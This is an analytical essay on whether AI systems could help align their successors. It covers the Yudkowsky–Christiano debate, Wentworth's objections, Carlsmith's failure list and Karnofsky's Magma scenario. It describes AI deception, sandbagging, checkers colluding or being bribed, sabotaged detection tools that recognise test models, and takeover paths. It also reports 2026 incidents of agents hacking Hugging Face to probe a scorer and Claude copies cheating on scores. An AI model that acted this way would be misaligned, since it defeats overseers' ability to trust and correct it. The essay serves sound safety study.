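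Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot rule out danger by watching how a system behaves, since a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead them. He also roughly estimated that if deceiving the programmers is a typical problem of superintelligence, with half of the other problems appearing earlier and half later, then about half of all the problems will first appear after systems can deceive the people looking for them.

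Christiano thought this did not change the odds much. Researchers could study deception in advance by deliberately producing it in weaker systems. If they learned to prevent it, they could move on to the problems that appear later. If they failed, deception alone would be enough for disaster, whatever other problems there were. Yudkowsky had allowed for such studies but doubted that laboratory solutions would still work on far more capable systems.

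Christiano also thought a system was unlikely to hide its abilities and wait, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training removes systems that hold back. He therefore expected a system able to design microscopic machines to come after others that had done something slightly less impressive.

This is a good reply for work that developers can measure. If a program scores every training method, a system that deliberately proposes poor ones will get low scores, and training will push it to do better. But sabotage would be hardest to catch in the research that is already the most difficult to check. A system could do superb work wherever there is a score and still mislead people about a question that has none, such as whether a method will work on much more capable models.

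Developers might have one AI check another. *AGI Ruin* warns that such schemes stop working once AIs can cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. In Yudkowsky's example, a designer AI with a hidden aim promises half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. But he notes that the checker must be able to verify the promise, which human-level AI could not do. The objection therefore applies to systems well above the useful range. There is more hope for checks between systems within that range, although those systems could still share blind spots.

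Christiano added that developers can train and select systems until one raises compelling objections to another's proposals, so they don't need the checkers' goodwill. He also expected AI to become better at research than at manipulating people if developers trained it mainly for research and gave it research tools.

In *Godzilla Strategies*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a different objection, that plans of this kind are brittle. People use one AI to oversee another because they can't see the problems themselves, so if the overseer misses something, nobody else will notice. If one AI builds another and the second turns out badly, people have no better test for it, because they would already have used that test on the first. He was confident that something unforeseen would go wrong, and did not think answering each known objection would help.

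Several readers replied that engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers, for example, store data with error-correcting codes, which can repair a damaged bit. But engineers can rely on such codes because they have a mature theory of the errors they are likely to meet, and because those errors are mostly independent. There is no comparable theory of the mistakes that two AI systems will make.

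A better reply was that the first system need not be dangerous. It could be about as capable as an ordinary person, so that people could understand it, and it could help train a slightly more capable system. At some stage, a system that was still aligned might report that the next one would be dangerous and that nobody knew how to control it. People would then know where the useful range ends, provided that the system could tell and was honest about it.

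Wentworth accepted that AI overseers might have a decent chance of working if people had very good interpretability tools. But he argued that the tools would then provide nearly all of the safety, and that adding another powerful AI might even make things worse. His point suggests that a developer could use the system that writes interpretability code just to build the tools, then test them and never rely on the system's opinion about whether another AI is safe.

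To test a tool, the developer might train 20 models with different hidden aims and see whether the tool finds them. If it finds all 20, it is probably good at finding aims of this kind. A tool with an independent one-in-three chance of missing each aim would find all 20 only about once in 3,300 attempts. But an aim that nobody planted may look different inside a model, and a saboteur would try to build a tool that finds the planted aims and misses its own. A system with poor strategic judgement would probably struggle to do this without leaving evidence in the code. It could still cheat in simpler ways, such as by writing a tool that recognises the test models.

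### Does takeoff leave any time?

Even if a useful and honest system is possible, people may have it for only a short time. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AGI at a "weirdly" human level and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody turned it up. He thought the period when only a very few developers had AGI would last between three months and two years, at best.

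These figures are less hopeless than Yudkowsky made them sound, since fast AI researchers could fit many years of work into two. But the outlook is worse if an AGI can be turned up, by which he meant running the same system with more computing power and letting it search for longer. He observed that GPT-3 could not be turned up in this way and suspected that the first truly dangerous system could. The leading systems of 2026 can be, since their users can let them reason for longer or run more copies. A developer that wants its systems to be useful but not yet dangerous therefore has to limit how it runs them, as well as which new ones it trains.

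Christiano agreed with much of this. He saw no strong technical barrier around human level, and thought AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to most of it over a few years. He thought the world might change beyond recognition within years, possibly months, of the first large effects. But he denied that there is a critical point at which AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He expected systems to get gradually better at AI research, as at other research, so they could make superhuman contributions to alignment before any extremely fast self-improvement.

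He did not claim that this solves the problem, since there is no guarantee that AI will solve alignment if people can't. He had also written that AI's speed and low cost would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed superhuman understanding of much of the world, but he later retracted the part about alignment. His remaining claim is that AI will transform the world before it needs such understanding, which leaves open whether alignment will be among the first things it can do without people.

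Soares feared that the range in which a system is useful but not yet dangerous would end suddenly. His slightly earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, describes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities start to extend to many new fields at once but its alignment does not. He compared this to human history. Much of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks, and evolution has had little chance to correct the results, such as birth control. An AI might likewise gain most of its ability from something other than the training in which people corrected its behaviour.

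If Soares is right, good behaviour inside the range is poor evidence about what follows. Soares complained that other researchers expected to change their minds when they saw trouble coming, whereas he did not expect much more warning than people already had. This makes his view hard to test, because a long period without serious trouble is as consistent with it as with Christiano's. Christiano answered that nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI requires a drastic leap from low intelligence to high. Developers can continue to train a system as its ability rises.

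A small version of the culture Soares had in mind already exists. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, copies of Claude built on one another's results. So far, AI systems keep much of this shared knowledge in ordinary text, which people can read, though they may not have time to read it all.

Even if AI progress is gradual, a plan to bootstrap alignment depends on how hard it is to stop at a system that can do autonomous research but is not yet much more competent than people. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* observed that AI might improve predictably until it can do research on its own, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it.

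Some necessary parts of alignment research may also be very hard to speed up, even if other parts go much faster, a point that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* credits to Soares. In the example of the developer with 16 months, the plan would fail if one essential study took two years, however many copies worked on the rest.

The other two questions may matter little if time is short. Suppose the system that writes interpretability code is honest and has no dangerous abilities, but can write code for its own successor as well as it writes research tools. If the successor arrives in four months with good strategic judgement, the developer will have had four months of safe help. To get more, the developer has to delay the successor, and should probably keep the current system from working on it in the meantime.

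Companies may be unwilling to use AI for alignment research, because an AI that can do it can also do work that customers will pay for. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* finds the same bootstrapping step in plans by DeepMind, Anthropic and three individual researchers, but casts doubt on whether companies will spend their resources on it once they have such an AI.

### Carlsmith's list and the evidence of 2026

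Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) examined how such automation might fail. People may be unable to evaluate the research. The systems may be scheming, or hiding aims of their own, and may sabotage the work or hold back their best efforts. Developers may also run out of time, or fail to put enough data and labour into getting good research from their systems. Carlsmith still thought there was a real chance of success. Much of his hope rested on automating experimental research first and using the results to make systems trustworthy enough for questions that experiments can't settle.

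Difficulty in evaluating research belongs on the list because it can arise without dangerous abilities or sabotage. An honest system too weak to overpower anyone may still produce arguments that nobody can judge. A wide gap between the useful and dangerous levels of capability would help with this only if people used the time to get better at judging such arguments.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, from November 2025, objects to the plan without relying on any particular failure. It argues that companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, don't expect to solve it themselves, and intend to rely on a technique nobody has used before. This is a strong reason not to stake everything on the technique, but a weaker reason not to try it on systems whose failures people could survive, since those trials would test it.

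By 2026, such trials had begun. AI systems that had not overpowered anyone found training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, which favours Christiano's view that useful help would come first. One of these systems did badly when it had to choose its own approach to an open question. This favours Ngo, because the system's skill at engineering had not come with equal judgement about how to direct it. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he thought a dangerous mind was needed for other parts of alignment, not for fixing measurable failures in small models.

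Other events that year give his view more support. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation that found about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, also during tests.

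The incidents are a fairly close match to red cars and blue cars, because the skills that make a system good at repairing software also help it break into computers. They show that systems can be useful and do serious unauthorised things at the same stage of development, but not that useful systems can already defeat their overseers. The developers were able to investigate the incidents and change their safeguards, which supports Christiano's belief that people can learn from failures before a fatal one.

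The evidence on sabotage is mixed. METR judged that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is different from plotting against their overseers. But a system willing to break into another company to learn how it is scored might also falsify a research result to get a better score. Copies of Claude had also cheated in Anthropic's alignment experiments.

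The attack also gives reason to doubt how well developers can recognise danger. It ended on 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. At the dangerous level, a week could be far too long. OpenAI later stopped some of its training, which shows that a leading developer can hold back when it sees a reason to. But OpenAI was responding to an incident that had already happened, and a developer near the dangerous level would have to stop before one happened.

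## The 2022 plans for a cautious company with months in hand

In the summer of 2022, Holden Karnofsky worked on how an AI developer that stops before an accident should use the time. He was then one of the heads of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra helped him. They described an imaginary company, Magma, that is about to build AI able to transform the world. In Cotra's version, Magma takes only obvious precautions, and its AI takes over. In Karnofsky's, Magma is careful and has some months to spare. Its early systems help with alignment research and check one another's work, and the company holds back stronger systems until people and trusted AI can supervise them.

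Karnofsky (2022) credits much of the content of *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* to Paul Christiano, who had earlier proposed amplification, and Carl Shulman, who had asked whether untrustworthy emulations could help build trustworthy ones.

### Planning as if it were about to happen

Karnofsky wanted to know which actions would make advanced AI go better, partly so that he could make more grants. But the same action may help or do harm depending on how events unfold. For example, money that keeps a careful company ahead is well spent if the main danger is a reckless rival, but may make things worse if the main danger is the race itself.

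In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) proposed setting some of this uncertainty aside by answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a radically different future, mainly by speeding up science and technology. The term "nearcasting" comes from "nowcasting", in which election forecasters estimate who would win if people voted today. That is easier than predicting the real election.

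He thought a nearcast would be a useful starting point that people could adjust for ways the future might differ. It would also apply best if transformative AI came very soon, when people would have the least time to prepare. He accepted that people may be bad at reasoning about imaginary futures and that any nearcast would look silly in places later.

His nearcast makes these assumptions:

- Magma has good reason to believe that it can build transformative AI within a year.
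- It would use a training method called human feedback on diverse tasks.
- It can delay a system by six months to two years for the sake of safety without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one.
- AI has many new commercial uses but has not yet made the economy grow explosively, and people still know little about what goes on inside a model.

The plan depends most on the delay, which Karnofsky assumed rather than derived from evidence. He suggested that a company might have that much time because it had more money, better algorithms or better staff than its competitors, or because its closest competitors were about as careful as it was. A one-year technical lead lasts until somebody catches up or steals the model. If the year depends on a competitor's caution, a single decision by that competitor's board could end it, but an agreement between the companies could extend it to two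 years.

The assumptions also imply a fast takeoff, since Magma is a year away from transformative AI in a world that AI has barely changed. Karnofsky thought this was one of the main ways reality would probably differ from his scenario. He kept it because one large decision is easier to think about than twenty small ones, each about whether to release a system slightly more dangerous than the last.

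### Magma without special precautions

Karnofsky took the company and its training method from a story published in July 2022 by Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Magma trains one large model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer:

1. Alex learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data.
2. It learns to imitate what a person would do at a computer.
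3. It practises many kinds of task, such as solving mathematical puzzles, writing software and giving business advice, and trains to earn high rewards. People set the rewards by judging its work or by accepting an automatic score.

Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research. Cotra argues that this would probably end badly:

1. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher reward than honest work.
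2. Alex understands how Magma trains it, including what its judges tend to notice.
3. Training therefore favours a system that looks honest and deceives people when this pays.
4. Once the copies are changing the world faster than people can follow, people can no longer control them closely. Taking over then becomes the best way for Alex to achieve most goals, including high rewards.
5. If people stop an attempted takeover and punish it, they teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

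The third step is the easiest to dispute. Training rewards behaviour, and an honest system would also earn high rewards most of the time. Karnofsky knew people who thought training would probably not produce this sort of deception. He disagreed, but said the situation would look good if they were right, because developers could then find bad behaviour by testing and remove it by training.

In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, copies of Claude looked for ways to raise their scores without doing the work, which supports the first step. This cheating is weaker evidence for the third step, because the copies often revealed it in their written reasoning, whereas Alex would have hidden it.

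Cotra's conclusion that a takeover was more likely than not depended on three assumptions: that the training method would keep working as models grew, that companies would race to build the most powerful AI they could, and that they would take only simple precautions against a takeover. She adopted the last two to show what would happen without special effort, not because she believed them. She also did not expect events to follow her story closely. She thought progress would more likely be slower, with several specialised models dividing the work and developers continuing to train their systems while customers used them.

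She also doubted that companies would stop in time. She wrote that many safety researchers hoped companies would push ahead until they reached a "dangerous zone" and then pause, but she was much less optimistic. She thought that if very powerful AI were possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would try to build it, and everybody else would feel pressure to get there first.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 while competitors were close, so competitive pressure does not always prevent a pause. But Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, whereas Magma may need a year or more. Stopping will also be harder when the next system is expected to bring a much larger advantage.

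### What Magma does with its time

Karnofsky dropped the assumptions that Magma races and that it takes only simple precautions. If his Magma builds and uses transformative AI, it may cause a catastrophe itself, which he calls action risk. If it decides not to, someone less careful may cause one instead, which he calls inaction risk. Magma tries to reduce inaction risk without taking on too much action risk.

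Karnofsky describes the available measures without putting them on a timetable. They fit together roughly in this order:

1. Magma improves its security, so that a misaligned system has fewer chances to escape or interfere with its own training.
2. It trains limited systems that are less likely to be dangerous. Some know little about their own situation, some care only about immediate results, and some earn rewards for plans that make sense to people, whatever happens when people carry them out.
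3. It gives these systems narrow jobs, such as finding security flaws, studying the inner workings of other models and looking for new ideas about alignment.
4. It has different AI systems check one another, and it tests whether its methods are really producing systems that behave as intended.
5. It trains a slightly more capable system if people and the existing systems can still supervise it. The new system joins the research, and Magma repeats the process.
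6. When it has systems that are both powerful and probably safe, it uses them to protect the rest of the world as well.

Alignment research begins with the limited systems, and AI does more of it in each round. Karnofsky thought a limited system might have useful insights if it could learn from a mature research process. That condition is hard to meet because alignment research has no settled process for a system to copy. The automated research of 2026 avoided this problem by giving Claude a score to improve.

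In Jan Leike's plan for an alignment MVP, the AI does research. Magma's systems also patch software that a hostile AI might exploit, help governments monitor dangerous projects, produce evidence of the risk and suggest ways to slow the race. Magma can therefore benefit from a system that is poor at research. If the system can patch a thousand security holes but has no ideas about alignment, it still makes the next system a little less dangerous to test.

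Research has a large advantage over these other uses because it can reduce both of Magma's dangers. A better training method makes Magma's own systems safer, and Magma can share it with competitors. As Christiano had also pointed out, this works best if the method takes few extra resources to use.

### How fast to scale up

The fifth step turns the plan into a slowdown. Karnofsky wanted Magma to avoid having an untrusted system vastly more capable than the systems Magma understands. He added that Magma might restrict a system's ability to build improved successors when the company can't be confident of supervising them. Magma would therefore move only as fast as people and their trusted systems can judge each new system, even if its engineers could build one sooner.

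This would be impossible if AI jumped straight from limited to far superhuman ability. Karnofsky reported an argument that Magma would not have to skip any steps even if somebody discovered an extremely powerful method overnight. Magma could run the method with very little computing power, obtain a modest system, and use that to supervise a slightly stronger one. He found this plausible and didn't know the counter-argument.

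This argument has at least two problems. First, ability may not rise smoothly with computing power, so the weaker version might be useless and the next one already too strong. Yudkowsky expected the useful range to be this narrow. Second, Magma has to choose the weaker version, while a competitor that finds the same method can run it at full power. So Magma may be able to take small steps, but it needs a lead to have time for them.

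Another problem arises after several successful rounds. Early systems may be safe only because of a balance. One might, for instance, leave people in control because it suspects that any chance to take over is a test. A more capable system may be able to tell a real chance from a test, so Magma has to establish the balance again each time. Karnofsky hoped that AI would eventually help produce "decisively" aligned systems, which would pose no threat even if they had a clear opportunity to take over. If producing them takes extraordinary ability, Magma will have to go through many rounds first, each with a new risk of failure, as in Armstrong's chain.

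### Would the systems keep one another in check?

Karnofsky thought one of the most important open questions was whether AI systems could reliably check one another. An AI checker has an advantage over a person because it may think like the system it examines. It needs only the same unusual abilities as that system, not greater capability, to notice the same opportunities for deception.

But people still have to decide which system is right when two disagree, and the evidence on debate suggests this will often be hard. The systems might also cooperate against people, as Yudkowsky had warned. To make such cooperation harder, Karnofsky recommended using systems that differ in ability, incentives and information. He thought even dishonest checkers would be somewhat useful, because systems rewarded for finding security flaws would probably reveal some real ones while hiding the most important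 ones.

He also argued that Magma doesn't need perfect checks, since even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make deceiving much less rewarding. Critics replied that this depends on how often the overseers mistakenly accuse honest systems.

Honest work earns a reward of 1, and successful deception earns 2. The overseers catch deception 5 per cent of the time, and any system they accuse pays a penalty of L. They also wrongly accuse honest systems with probability f. Honesty pays better than deception if

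(1 − f) − fL > 0.95 × 2 − 0.05L.

| Honest work wrongly accused | Penalty above which honesty pays better | Average reward for honest work at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 23 | 0.76 |
| 4% | 94 | −2.80 |
| 5% | No penalty is enough | – |

When overseers wrongly accuse 4 per cent of honest work, a penalty high enough to deter deception makes honest work unattractive too, so a system that seeks reward would do best by staying idle. The critics are therefore right that a small chance of detection is not enough by itself.

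However, Karnofsky's claim was about an increase in that chance, and the calculation supports it. If the overseers catch 20 per cent of deception instead of 5, with the same 4 per cent of false accusations, the penalty needed falls from 94 to 4, and honest work still earns 0.80 on average. Better detection helps a great deal once detection is clearly more common than false accusation. Magma would have to measure both rates to know whether it had reached that point. If the overseers believe that they catch half of all deception but really catch a twentieth, they will set the penalty far too low. None of this works on a system that has learned to pursue something other than reward.

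One critic made the much broader objection that people have already tried these tools on one another. Organisations try to understand what motivates their staff, restrict what they may do, and set up departments to review each other's decisions. Yet human institutions have together built the technologies that now threaten humanity. The critic doubted that the same tools would make a group of untrustworthy AIs trustworthy as a whole, and wanted to start with a theory of what makes a system trustworthy.

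The comparison is a useful warning, but it proves less than it seems to. A bank's controls can stop its clerks from stealing even if the bank lends money to a weapons factory. Magma's controls similarly have a specific job, to stop its systems from deceiving people and seizing power, and civilisation's overall record is weak evidence of whether they can do it. Magma can also do things with an AI that no employer can do with an employee, such as run the same test on a thousand identical copies.

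The objection applies more strongly to Magma's managers. They decide whether a worrying test result is a reason to wait, and they lose money and influence if they wait. Even AI systems that check one another perfectly will not help if the managers ignore what those systems find.

### When to wait and when to act

When discussing deployment, Karnofsky added an imaginary agency to the scenario and assumed that both it and Magma would act for the good of humanity. The agency monitors the leading AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. It might be anything from a private non-profit to an international body created by treaty, and much of its influence would come from governments' trust in its advice.

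Magma should avoid using its systems widely until it has good reason to trust them. Meanwhile, it works on alignment and security, makes agreements with other companies, and shares what it learns about avoiding misalignment. It has to share selectively, because the same information may help a careless company build more powerful AI. Security matters at this stage because a thief could run a stolen model immediately, as with a stolen emulation.

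When its systems are powerful and probably safe, Magma should release them for defence, research and monitoring. If careful companies' systems have more resources than dangerous ones, this may contain the danger for a while and give Magma time for another round of research. This could extend the original six months to two years.

If the danger from others is still too great, the agency could ask governments to suppress dangerous AI projects, in the worst case by cyberattack or the threat of military force. Karnofsky accepted that Magma might have to use a system with a real risk of catastrophe because others would otherwise use something worse. He called this a true last resort and wanted a high bar for it, because any company is likely to believe too easily that the world is better off if it acts first.

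This exception is dangerous in practice because every company in a race could use it to justify going ahead, and several could sincerely believe at the same time that it applied to them. An outside agency helps most here, since it has no system of its own to release.

The choice between waiting and acting can be put as a simple rule. Let r be the chance that Magma's system causes a catastrophe if Magma releases it now, and R the chance for a rival's system. Let h be the chance that the rival releases its system during the next month, and d the amount by which a month of research would reduce r. If Magma waits for a month and then acts, the chance of catastrophe is

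hR + (1 − h)(r − d).

This is lower than r, so waiting is better, if

d > h(R − r) / (1 − h).

With r = 30 per cent, R = 60 per cent and h = 5 per cent, Magma should wait if a month of research reduces its own risk by more than 1.6 percentage points. It should therefore act now if its human staff can cut the risk by only one point a month, but wait if AI raises this to four points.

So AI help can be a reason to delay for longer, even though it also lets Magma finish any given piece of research sooner. The benefit eventually runs out. Suppose several months of research have brought Magma's risk down to 10 per cent, and the remaining problems are harder, so another month would reduce it by only two points. That is below the threshold, which is now 2.6 points because the rival's system is so much riskier than Magma's, so Magma should act. If Magma shares its methods and brings the rival's risk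 down to 20 per cent, the threshold falls to about half a point, and Magma can wait again.

The rule looks only one month ahead, and nobody could measure these numbers accurately. A company that wanted to release its system could also choose numbers that support doing so. But the rule does show which facts matter, including how careful the rival is, which is easy to overlook. If the rival is nearly as careful as Magma, waiting adds little risk, even if the rival is only weeks behind.

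Critics also thought Magma should be more willing to let another company go first. Luck plays some part in alignment, so the most careful company will not always have the safest system. Suppose Magma's system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned and a rival's has 4 per cent. Magma runs a test that nine in ten aligned systems pass and nine in ten misaligned ones fail. Its system has an 82 per cent chance of failing, and if it fails, its chance of being aligned falls to about 1 per cent. The rival's untested system is then more likely to be aligned, but 4 per cent is still too low for anyone to release it.

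An agreement to test every system and use only the safest would therefore be better than letting the leader decide alone, but it would be hard to keep. A company whose system tested as less safe would have to give up using it because of a result it might prefer to doubt. OpenAI's Charter contained a promise of roughly this kind, which ran into trouble within about a year. This suggests keeping such an agreement depends heavily on contracts signed long before the test.

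### An eighteen-month lead

Karnofsky did not say how much research Magma would need. The numbers in the following timeline are only illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Magma has 18 months before a competitor can deploy a similar system. It spends the first three months securing its computers and testing its limited systems, while people do the alignment research without AI. The whole research programme would take the human staff 60 months, and the resulting system needs another three months of tests at ordinary speed.

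| | People alone | AI makes research 3 times as fast | AI makes research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research left after month 3, in months of human work | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Time this takes | 57 months | 19 months | 5.7 months |
| Research ends | Month 60 | Month 22 | Month 9 |
| Tests end | Month 63 | Month 25 | Month 12 |
| Compared with the 18-month lead | 45 months late | 7 months late | 6 months early |

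With a tenfold speed-up, Magma can finish within its lead and have half a year left to deal with surprises. With a threefold speed-up, it falls seven months short. It would then have to persuade its competitors to wait, risk releasing a system before the work is done, or use weaker systems to make the world safer while the research continues.

Seven months is still much easier to ask for than 45. If people do all the research, the case for a slowdown depends on companies and governments enforcing an agreement for years, through several changes of leadership. With AI research assistants, the threefold case still requires an agreement, but one that a few companies might manage by themselves.

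However, some work can't go faster no matter how many AI systems help. Karnofsky's example is a secure operating system, which takes far longer to develop than a fix for a particular flaw. He thought settling disputes between AI systems might also benefit from extra time. If Magma needs a new operating system before it can test the final model, and building it takes ten months from the end of month 3, testing cannot begin until month 13. The tenfold case then ends in month 16 instead of month 12, with two months to spare. Making the research twenty times as fast would not bring that date forward.

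If Magma had begun work on the operating system a year earlier, when its AI was still too weak to help, that work would no longer hold anything up. A company therefore has good reason to begin the slowest jobs before it has an AI system that they could delay. Karnofsky likewise thought it could be very important for people to understand the risks ahead of time.

The 18 months may also shrink, because Magma's competitor can use AI for its own research, which is mostly on making AI more capable. If that research doubles in speed from the end of month 6, the competitor covers the remaining 12 months of progress in six and catches up in month 12. In the tenfold case, Magma would then finish its tests just in time if nothing else delayed them. If Magma still needed the operating system, it would be four months late. A company that measures its lead before AI speeds up its competitors' research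 will therefore overestimate how long it can wait.

### How likely was it to work?

Karnofsky said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in his scenario below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and he gave no single probability that Magma would succeed. He was hopeful because only a few companies led the field, and he thought there was a solid chance that all of them would invest heavily in safety and accept long delays. He worried that one careless company might spoil this, and that AI might quickly become too capable for anyone to supervise.

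Two readers who worked through the scenario in detail put the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe at 25 and 56 per cent. They thought a few more months of study might move the first estimate to anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent, and the second to anywhere between 42 and 78 per cent. The more pessimistic reader doubted that a collection of imperfect measures would be enough unless it also led to a real theoretical understanding of alignment. He expected AI to help develop that understanding, and all the routes to success he considered most promising used a lot of AI assistance.

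All of these figures are judgements about an imaginary company that already has at least six months and wants to use them well. They would be lower for a company without either advantage. So they are not estimates of the chance that alignment research done by AI would succeed in the real world, where a company would first have to get the time and then choose to use it.

### The plan after 2022

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Karnofsky set out a playbook with four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. All four were already in the Magma scenario. The last three can begin before any AI is capable of research, and they determine how much time there will be once one is. For example, good security stops a thief from ending the careful company's lead overnight, and standards can make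 a rival's haste less dangerous.

The interview also gave a reason for caution about the AI systems that are supposed to do research during these months. If the world's computers could run tens or hundreds of billions of machines with human-level intelligence, their numbers alone could give them enormous influence. Likewise, if Magma runs ten thousand copies of a misaligned system as researchers, those copies could work together against it. Magma therefore has to limit how many copies it runs and what they can do together, as well as how capable each one is. The attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined, shows that this is a practical concern even with systems far from transforming the world.

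That incident partly bore out another of Karnofsky's suggestions, that a few prominent accidents, short of a catastrophe, could make AI companies and regulators highly averse to risk. OpenAI stopped some of its training after it found out what its agents had done, but not every developer stopped, and nobody knows how long such caution lasts once the accident is no longer news.

Like Magma, the leading companies that paused in 2026 gave up time for safety, but their stated purpose was different. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted time to strengthen their safeguards, which Magma would do in its first months. AI could do some of that work, but its help was not the reason they gave for the delay. Magma would keep waiting after repairing its safeguards, because each further month of work by its AI researchers would make the next system safer.

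OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people is closer to the central idea of Karnofsky's plan. He also wanted AI's progress to depend on people's ability to supervise it, but in his version trusted AI systems help with that supervision, so the limit rises as they improve. If the limit depends only on what people can judge unaided, AI research assistants can't raise it, and the slowdown might have to last much longer.
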